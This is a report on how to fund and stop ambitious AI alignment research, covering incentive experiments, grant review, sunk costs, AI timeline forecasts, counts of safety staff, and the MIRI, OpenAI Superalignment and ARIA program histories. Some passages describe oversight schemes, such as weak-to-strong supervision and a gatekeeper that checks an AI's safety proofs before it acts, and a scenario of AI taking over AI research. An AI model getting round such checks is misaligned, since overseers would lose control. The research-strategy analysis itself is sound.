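In a laboratory, researchers can vary the incentives and hold everything else fixed. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had 379 people at Harvard Business School's laboratory run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing a location, recipe, color and price in each. In a letter to the players, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried selling anywhere else. The best location was by a school, but moving there paid off only if the player also changed much of the recipe and the price.

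Some players got a fixed wage, and some got half their profits from all 20 rounds. Others got half their profits from only the last 10 rounds, so failing early did not reduce their pay. Two more groups had this last contract, but their game would end after round 10 if they had earned less than 800 francs (the game's currency) by then. One of these groups would receive 250 francs if that happened.

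| Contract | Choices away from the business district, rounds 1–10 | Players who ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Share of later profits only | 82% | 80% |
| Later profits, with threat of termination | 47% | 45% |
| Later profits, with threat and payment | 59% | 65% |

Players on a fixed wage were free to explore, but they put in less effort and fewer of them kept careful notes. Those with a share of all profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Players might have taken the contract itself as a hint that exploring would be profitable, so Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-sharing contracts and rolled a die to assign one to each person. Of those assigned the contract that did not penalize early failure, 69% still found the best location.

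The last two figures in the table overstate the success of the threatened groups because they leave out players whose game ended early. Counting those players as failures lowers the figures to about 37% without the payment and 47% with it. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location after round 10, the benefit of the payment was too small to distinguish from chance, though the harm from the threat was clear either way.

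A footnote limits how far this result counts against kill criteria. Ederer and Manso explain that the threat's effect depends crucially on the target they set, which players could reach without exploring. Following the letter was enough to pass, so the safest course was not to explore. An alignment team that must publish two papers in its first year is in the same position, but a team that must predict some fact about a network on which its theory has never been tested can pass only by attempting the hard part of its research.

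The experiment was an hour-long game in which the designers had put the best location somewhere new. If the old manager's strategy had been the best one available, the contract that encouraged exploring would have wasted the players' time. The AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* describes an attempt to repeat the main comparison, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and scheduled to run from March 2025 to April 2026. The entry lists no results.

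### Whether reviewers penalize new ideas

Patience after a grant begins doesn't help proposals that reviewers reject. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment on reviewers during a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals.

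To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal a set of standard keywords, about 12 on average. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. Among proposals that were similar in topic, length, references and the author's record, the most novel scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, or about one standard deviation of the scores. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this penalty. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

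The estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, novel proposals scored only 0.25 points below the others, a gap that could have been due to chance. The adjusted figure comes from only 689 of the scores, because Boudreau and his colleagues had the necessary information only for authors at the host university.

Random assignment can't settle whether the penalty for novelty is deserved, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel work may really be worse on average. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty. That makes caution a less likely explanation, but the study has no data on which proposals would have succeeded.

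Random assignment does support a less famous result from the same experiment. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, probably because experts see more of the flaws. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. If a funder sends a theory of neural networks to five theorists and a testing project to five people who don't build tests, the theory may lose for that reason alone. The funder can avoid much of this bias by having the same people score both.

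Azoulay and Greenblatt found a similar pattern when scientists apply to renew their grants. They studied more than 100,000 standard NIH project grants from 1980 to 2015 and measured risk in four ways: whether the results were extreme, whether they disrupted earlier work, whether the scientist had changed direction, and whether the project stood out from its field. By all four measures, the NIH renewed risky grants much less often. Some of those refusals may have been right, because a risky project that has failed is often a poor candidate for renewal, but scientists who expect to need a renewal still have a good reason to avoid risk.

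### How ARPA-E ends projects

ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, gives its program directors more freedom than NIH reviewers have. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reports that about half the projects ARPA-E funded had low review scores. The law that created the agency also requires program directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, as the National Academies note in their review.

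By early 2014, ARPA-E had terminated only 18 of its 362 projects, or 5%, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that program directors rate each project every quarter. They rate it green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. Over the agency's first six years, 55% of the ratings were green, 38% were yellow and 7% were red.

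Of the projects rated red in one quarter, 66% were still red in the next, 29% had improved to yellow and 5% to green. All but three of the terminated projects were rated red when they ended, but some other projects recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to the end.

About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. If two thirds of those stayed red for another quarter, a rule of stopping projects after two consecutive red quarters would have ended about 25% of all projects, perhaps five times as many as ARPA-E ended. Some of those projects would have recovered, while others probably used money that could have gone to better projects, and the ratings can't show how many there were of each.

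The ratings are also not fully independent, because the same person rates a project and recommends ending it. Terminated projects would therefore be expected to have red ratings. Directors can also change the milestones, and in 17% of projects they did so at least once a year on average. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research more productive. This is plausible, but without a comparison group the data mainly show that an agency can work this way.

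### Continuing after a loss

ARPA-E's directors may have been patient because they knew their projects well, or because people dislike admitting a mistake. Barry Staw tested the second explanation in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive allocating research money between a company's two divisions. Half chose which division would get the first $10 million, and the rest learned that somebody else had chosen. All the students then saw how the chosen division had done and split another $20 million between the two.

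Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave the failing division about $13 million, while students in the other three situations gave the chosen division $8–9 million. Disappointing results therefore made little difference unless the student was responsible for the original decision.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer studied how past spending affects decisions to spend more. In one of their questions, a company has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar can't detect when a rival starts selling a better one. In response, 85% of people favored spending the last million. Only 17% did when the question left out the earlier spending and just proposed using a million dollars for such a plane. Part of that gap may be reasonable, since a million dollars is more likely to finish a plane that is 90% complete.

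They also ran a test with real money, randomly charging the first 60 people who bought season tickets at a university theater either the full price of $15 or a lower price. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used about 4.1 tickets each, compared with 3.3 for the others. The difference disappeared in the second half.

Later research supports the sunk cost effect, but not its size in the plane example. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people in 36 groups whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather. People who imagined having paid for the ticket were about 0.3 standard deviations more willing to go than people who imagined getting it free. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found that both sunk costs and responsibility for the first decision make people more likely to persist.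 But in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), Friedman and colleagues found that price had a small and erratic effect in a computer game where players paid to reach an island and then dug for treasure.

People can also quit too soon. Chip Heath found in 1995 that people who set a budget for a project often stop when it runs out, even if finishing would be worth the remaining cost. A team with a fixed kill date could make the same mistake.

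The effect of responsibility might also apply to research leaders, though the exact percentages would probably differ from those for students answering a questionnaire. Leaders know the subject, have colleagues who may object, and have months to decide, all of which could weaken the effect. But they may lose staff and reputation by admitting a mistake, while the students lose nothing, and this could strengthen it.

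Evidence from real organizations is mixed. Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left (*Escalation at the Credit Window*, 1997). The new managers may have been more willing to write off loans they hadn't made, but a bank in trouble is also more likely to replace its managers.

At ARPA-E, program directors serve three-year terms, and 70% of projects changed directors at least once. The National Academies found no significant relationship between a change of director and early termination. If responsibility for having started a project were the main obstacle to stopping it, new directors should have ended more projects. The test is weak, since few projects were terminated and those that end early have less time to change directors. Still, a funder shouldn't assume that a new manager will be enough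 to end a failing program.

### What patience costs when time is short

The HHMI and lemonade results both suggest that people explore more when early failure doesn't ruin them. In the lemonade game, however, the three main contracts produced similar profits over the first ten rounds, and the explorers earned more only after that. If the game had unexpectedly ended at round 10, exploring would have gained them almost nothing.

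The more patience improves the odds of success, the more delay is worth accepting. In the earlier moonshot example, the deadline has about a 13% chance of arriving in each year between years 2 and 8 if it hasn't already arrived. If patience doubled the moonshot's chance of success, it would justify up to five years of delay, while a 40% relative increase would justify up to about two and a half. If the deadline's yearly chance were 30%, these limits would fall to about two years and one year. The HHMI study counted citations, so it can't be used to estimate how much patience improves a moonshot's chance of success.

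A funder can also end a project quickly but keep paying its researchers for a while, roughly as HHMI does with its two-year phase-out. In the moonshot example, the first-year test ends 67.5% of projects. Supporting each of those teams for an extra year would raise the average cost from 3.275 units to 3.95 and lower the value per unit spent from 0.107 to 0.089, still above the incremental program's 0.08. Supporting them for two extra years would lower it to 0.076, slightly below the incremental program's value.

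That calculation counts the extra year only as a cost, although the researchers would probably do something useful with it. Guaranteeing their pay may also lead to a better test, since they would have less reason to propose an easy one. If the test caught only half of the doomed projects instead of three quarters, the moonshot's value per unit would be 0.072, even without the cost of extra support. On these numbers, a year's guaranteed pay is worth its cost if it persuades teams to choose the harder test.

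## Forecasts of AI timelines and counts of alignment effort

So far, this report has used an invented number for the yearly chance of a deadline. A funder could estimate that chance from published forecasts, but those available in late 2026 range from 2027 to mid-century, and they are not all about the same event.

### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, expects the fastest progress. It forecasts when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, which is roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen before 2029, and his colleagues expected it later. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably happen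 in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development.

The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of this speedup, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal. But other reasonable assumptions put the total speedup between 1.1 and 2.9 times, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), and METR removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. At 1.1, AI would have raised the pace by only 8%. The study is a weak basis for moving a forecast by a year or more, though the forecasters know the subject well.

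A much larger group expects slower progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050.

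When a forecast date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, people quoting the date can easily leave out the condition. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The date with even odds overall is closer to 2057.

| Forecaster and date | Threshold | Median and spread |
|---|---|---|
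| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| One version of Kokotajlo's model, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2028 (10% by April 2027, 90% by September 2036) |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus users, September 2026 | AGI, by the site's own definition | February 2033 |
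| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defined it | 2047, if before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defined it | 2050, if before 2100 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |

The figures from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, and from Kokotajlo's model come from readers' comments on the AI Futures Project's August update. Halstead's numbers are lower than the 70% and nearly 90% his own model gave, because he thought the model was too confident.

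### Why definitions move the date by years

The forecasts in the table differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they answered different questions. A company could replace its researchers with AI long before any system met the panel's standard in every office job. At the start of 2026, Lifland's own medians for two definitions were about three years apart, with early 2032 for replacing software engineers and January 2035 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

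The wording of the question can matter even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. Their median forecast for the full automation of labor was more than 69 years later. Both phrases describe machines that can do nearly all human work, so I doubt that the researchers had a separate, well-considered forecast for each.

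The expert panel has also had trouble with wording. One of its earlier questions asked people to predict how the panel would judge AI progress by 2030, but the published summary treated the answers as ordinary probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text after critics objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question also depends on panelists' agreement, and experts might not agree that AGI exists until some years after it does.

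### METR's time horizon

METR also produces the most widely used measure of the trend. METR gives models software tasks and rates each by how long a human expert needs to finish it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this horizon has doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023.

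Estimates of how fast time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the suite had few tasks left that were hard enough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that shift would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months.

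However, equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard for AI to achieve. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so extrapolating from the whole trend line mixes easy progress with hard progress.

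A bigger problem is that it is unclear which horizon should count as the threshold. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an AI would need to replace software engineers from three years of human work to one year, at 80% reliability. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone makes his forecast date about six months earlier. The AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

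For this reason it now gives more weight to *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that the threshold was 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. He also treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound on current uplift, and starting from there would take 44 months. The forecast can therefore shift by nearly two years depending on how much AI helps programmers now, which nobody has measured well.

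*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did less well where the work needed judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment theory seems to need this kind of judgment, so forecasts based on coding trends may be too early about when AI could take over that work.

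### How the forecasts have moved, and which way they erred

In fall 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52 years. If ten people took part, the mean without that answer would be 10.4. The median implies arrival in 2032, within about a year of the Metaculus forecast this September, so someone who relied on the median would have had little reason to change plans since.

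Anyone planning around Kokotajlo's forecasts would have changed plans repeatedly. His median for AGI was 2027 until early 2025, then 2028, and by that August the end of 2029. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August, but found that they had improved only somewhat faster than in the past. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

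Forecasts then shortened. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for replacing software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, revised her own forecast within two months. On January 14 she predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March this looked much too low, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

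Broad panels have also tended to underestimate AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave them 8.6%, but AI systems did reach it. This spring's panel expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

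Forecasters who expect fast AI progress have mostly overestimated its pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. That shortfall may be closing if METR is right about Anthropic.

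Forecasters' accuracy also depends on what they are predicting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close. But they expected the leading companies' combined annualized revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected public concern about technology to be about three times what it was. The deadline depends on companies and governments as well as on benchmark scores, so it is probably harder to forecast than the scores alone.

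### How wide a distribution to use

Neither group's record is good enough for a planner to ignore the other group. Averaging their forecasts is one crude way to use both. In the table below, the panel's figures for 2050 and 2100 follow from what it published, and the rest are my rough readings.

| By the end of | Fast forecasters | Expert panel | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 65% | 3% | 34% |
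| 2034 | 90% | 12% | 51% |
| 2050 | 98% | 40% | 69% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The middle 80% of this mix runs from 2027 to about 2100, close to Ord's range of three to a hundred years. I think a planner should use a range about this wide. The weights are judgment calls, and they make the most difference in the near term. Giving the fast forecasters three quarters of the weight raises the figure for 2028 to about 50%, while giving them a quarter lowers it to about 19%. The fast forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown, so anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should lower their probabilities.

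The median of the mix is around 2034, which is a poor date to plan for because 34% of the probability falls in the first two years, only 17% in the next six, and 49% after that. A field that chose only projects suited to an eight-year deadline would be preparing for one of the less likely cases. Under this distribution, the eight-year moonshot from the earlier example would beat the incremental program if the moonshot included an early test, and would narrowly lose if it didn't.

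The deadline may come before the threshold, since developers need time to adopt a method, but it may also come after. Halstead allowed for anything from a few months to more than ten years between AI replacing software engineers and AI matching top experts at nearly everything. Human alignment work could be useful for much of that time, especially if people still had to decide which AI-written results to trust. A planner should therefore make the distribution of deadlines wider than the distribution of thresholds, rather than simply moving it a year or two earlier.

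### Counting people and money

A new team's contribution also depends on how many people are already working on the same thing, but the evidence on this is weaker. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent staff, twice as many as in 2022, with another 500 or so in policy and other nontechnical work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the technical work into research agendas and gives rough staff estimates for many of them, often as wide ranges.

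These categories group research by subject rather than ambition. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Some researchers in that field want a complete explanation, and others want a tool that works on current models. When Nanda's team gave up the first aim for the second, a count by subject may not have changed. ARC's work could reasonably go under theory or interpretability, so a reader who adds up the categories may count it twice or miss it.

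Alignment work inside companies is the largest source of uncertainty in these counts. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions is doing alignment work by the definition used here, but someone compiling a count might classify that engineer as product staff or not know the job exists. Suppose a count includes 600 people, 60 of them (10%) on ambitious programs, and omits another 300 inside companies. If all 300 do incremental work, the true share on ambitious programs is about 7%. If a third of them are on ambitious programs, it is about 18%.

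Funders' announcements show what they are willing to support, but not how the money was finally divided. In 2025, for example, the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Shares of money and staff can also differ considerably. If ten theorists cost $3 million a year, and ten experimenters cost the same plus $3 million in computing, the theorists are half the staff but receive a third of the money.

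Counts of alignment effort can show that a particular agenda has only a handful of people, but not that ambitious work in general is neglected. A small headcount is a good reason to look at an agenda, but it doesn't reveal whether few people have noticed the agenda or many have and thought it wouldn't work. It would be more useful to ask each team whether most of the benefit of its work depends on complete success, which assumption would make the work fail if false, and when the team expects its first real test.

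## Three alignment programs that were stopped or redirected

A small headcount doesn't show why people left an approach. They may have found that it didn't work, their employer may have stopped supporting it, or somebody else may have been about to produce the same results. MIRI, OpenAI and the British agency ARIA have each ended a major alignment effort, and the people involved have said enough to partly separate these explanations. Most of them made the decision or resigned around that time, so their accounts aren't neutral.

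### MIRI: a theory of agents and a new way to build AI

From 2013, MIRI mainly researched *agent foundations*, a mathematical theory of idealized agents. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions to reach its goals. MIRI's researchers doubted that anyone could reliably align a very capable AI while ideas such as "goal" and "trust" were so poorly understood.

One of their problems came from Gödel's work. Suppose an AI may build a more capable successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor will take an action only after proving, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. The first AI can't foresee all those actions, so it has to prove that whatever S proves to be safe really is safe. If the first AI also reasons in S, a close relative of the second incompleteness theorem prevents it from proving this. It could approve a successor that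 used a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor, and so on. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, one of MIRI's researchers, describes the broader question as when one intelligence can trust another.

In 2017, MIRI's leaders moved most of their effort to a program that involved more engineering. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which gradually adjusts the network's weights, and nobody designs the reasoning that results. MIRI wanted a practical way to build AI without gradient descent, so that people could understand how the system reasoned. It kept most of this work secret because the results might also help others build dangerous AI sooner.

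Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed," meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He couldn't tell whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or its theory was wrong. He also argued from timing alone: the field was working under a deadline, so a team whose work was going slowly enough should give up and look for something that could still affect the first very capable systems.

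Soares could apply this reasoning without knowing which of the three causes was responsible. But anyone else considering the same idea needs to know, because another team might succeed if MIRI's only problem was poor execution, but would waste its time if the theory was wrong.

MIRI's secrecy makes this hard to find out. Demski thinks secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He also says it was never clear to him what would happen if MIRI found something good enough. His account makes bad execution more plausible, but he was describing secret work in general, not the 2017 program specifically.

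A MIRI employee, speaking personally in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called a research push in 2020 and 2021 absolutely the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought MIRI had been fairly accurate about its projects' chances. That may be true, but outsiders can't check because MIRI hasn't published a full list of its projects, budgets and results, which a reader had requested.

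MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. If the deadline had a 10% chance of arriving each year, it would have a 19% chance of arriving during a two-year search. Continuing a project its leaders no longer believed in would have taken the same two years, but a group could lose less time by exploring alternatives before it stops its current project.

### From research to persuasion

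In 2023, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. After the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Either the drop in the value of research or the rise in the value of policy and communications work could have justified the move.

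MIRI's new plan, an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, was also a moonshot. MIRI called such efforts very unlikely to succeed but thought every other plan it knew of was worse.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, published her disagreement in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more experimental work and more technical work that regulators could use, such as ways to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. She also thought persuading AI companies and scientific advisers was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

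Nearly three years later, her doubts about regulation look justified. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying in April that the US Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. But MIRI was right that it could reach a large audience. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller, and in June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, though it is unclear how much MIRI contributed to that statement. MIRI also did part of what Thiergart proposed by building a technical governance team, which had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference this year.

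### Whether agent foundations failed or ran out of time

The agent foundations team lasted until the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. The leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group whose funds MIRI would hold, but decided it was best to part ways.

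Lack of time doesn't seem to fully explain why MIRI ended the program, because its leaders might not have continued even with thirty more years. MIRI was campaigning for a halt that would provide that time. A reader objected that a halt is useful only if researchers use the extra time, so MIRI seemed to have good reason to keep the team. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the employee was glad the work existed. Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to believe that people should find ways to raise their intelligence before attempting alignment.

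Both answers express doubt that the team would have succeeded even with more time. The reason MIRI gave, a shortage of time, was probably the main one, but its leaders had also lost some confidence in the approach.

They had no refutation to point to, and it is hard to see how they could have got one. A researcher in the field writes in *Agent foundations* that it is difficult even to think of how experiments would be relevant to the work. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* argues that conceptual progress is often invisible to outsiders until it suddenly arrives, as with Einstein and Darwin. This is a fair argument against closing a theory group because it has been quiet, but it doesn't answer Feyerabend's question of how long to wait, since a group making no progress would look the same from outside.

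The decision to close the team took time away from research even before the team closed. Demski lost much of the first half of 2024 to discussions of the decision, and later lost more time to applying for grants and looking for a job. Several people, some of them at MIRI, still advised him to carry on with roughly the same research. This advice is consistent with MIRI's decision, since an organization may have better things to fund even if the research is the best use of a particular researcher's unusual skills.

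Agent foundations is now a small field without a main institution. *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a five-day conference in March for about 35 people, the third in a series. AFFINE is a network that first sought money for several former MIRI researchers and received only a little. This spring it held a month-long seminar near Prague, for which it had announced Demski as one of the mentors. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research.

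The seminar's organizers told its thirty participants not to attempt anything they could make significant progress on in a month. *AFFINE* (2026) reports that participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, which shows that they valued it but not that the research is advancing. The retrospective also quotes Demski, who says a recent version of Claude lets him "just keep going and keep making progress" in a way he couldn't before.

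If AI speeds up the mathematics, work that looked too slow in 2024 might now be finished before the deadline, but a program built on a wrong theory would gain nothing. A group that closes a program should therefore record how much of the decision was due to lack of time and how much to lack of confidence in the idea.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. They planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and then run it at a very large scale.

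The team's best-known experiment studied how people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Since no such AI existed, the researchers had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and tested whether GPT-4 would merely copy the mistakes. On language tasks, their best method produced a model that performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than the weak model but well below GPT-4's full ability. The methods worked far less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to real alignment training.

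Much work remained after these results, but they came five months into a four-year program and were no reason to end it. In May 2024, ten months into the program, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work among its other research groups.

Leike gave an institutional explanation. MIRI reported at the time that he said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Neither source was neutral, since Leike had just resigned in protest and MIRI was a critic of OpenAI. But Leike was in a good position to know how much computing power his team had received, and OpenAI did not say that the research had failed.

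OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. This amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If the total had doubled every year, the allocation would have been only 2.5% of it three years later, even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full. A research leader who needs a steady share should ask for a percentage of whatever computing power the company has each year.

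Spreading the work among other groups could have had advantages, since those groups train the models people use. But a four-year goal needs somebody who is responsible for reaching it. The MIRI employee who assessed its past projects thought a project had a chance only when somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owned it.

OpenAI also disbanded its AGI readiness team that October, when Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on the subject, resigned, according to The Obsolete Newsletter's *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. That team worked on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI, so a flaw in Superalignment's technical plan is unlikely to explain its closure. Two closures in five months make an institutional cause more likely but don't prove one.

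The team's end should therefore only slightly change estimates of whether its research plan was viable. Suppose such a plan has a 20% chance of being viable, and that companies withdraw support from 20% of viable plans and 30% of the others, because plans with poor results lose support more easily. A withdrawal of support then lowers the chance to about 14%. In the earlier example, missing a single milestone lowered it to 10%. If companies withdrew support from viable and nonviable plans equally often, the estimate would stay at 20%.

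Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving to continue the same kind of research, and Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. The program's original four years would have ended in July 2027, and nobody can know what the team would have achieved with the computing power it was promised.

### ARIA's canceled award

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, backed by £59 million, began in 2024 with a plan for using powerful AI without trusting it. An AI that controlled part of a power grid, for example, would have to supply a proof that the chance of a blackout stayed below an agreed limit. The proof would use a mathematical model of the grid, and a *gatekeeper* would check the proof before letting the AI act. ARIA hoped working examples would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only with gatekeepers.

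ARIA later canceled an £18 million award, nearly a third of the budget, to one nonprofit for developing the machine learning during 2026 and 2027. Dalrymple, then the program's director, had come to expect general progress in AI to supply many of the same capabilities. He told ARIA that each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this. The chief technology officer suggested stopping, and the chief executive agreed on a call.

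If, for example, the nonprofit finished its system at the end of 2027 and general-purpose models matched it at the end of 2031, the £18 million would have bought a four-year lead. If those models match it by the middle of 2028 instead, the same money buys six months, an eighth as much, even if the nonprofit does everything it promised.

General-purpose AI models can now write long proofs that a computer can check, which supports Dalrymple on at least part of this. Writing a good mathematical model of a power grid and deciding what counts as safe take different skills from writing proofs, and the case for leaving those to general progress is weaker.

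The award was also meant to create an institution, which better AI models would not provide. ARIA's June 2025 call for proposals allowed up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organization, such as its board, its security and how it would keep to its mission. The new organization was supposed to take over maintaining the program's software in 2027. With the award gone, one open question in the program's current plan is who will maintain that software.

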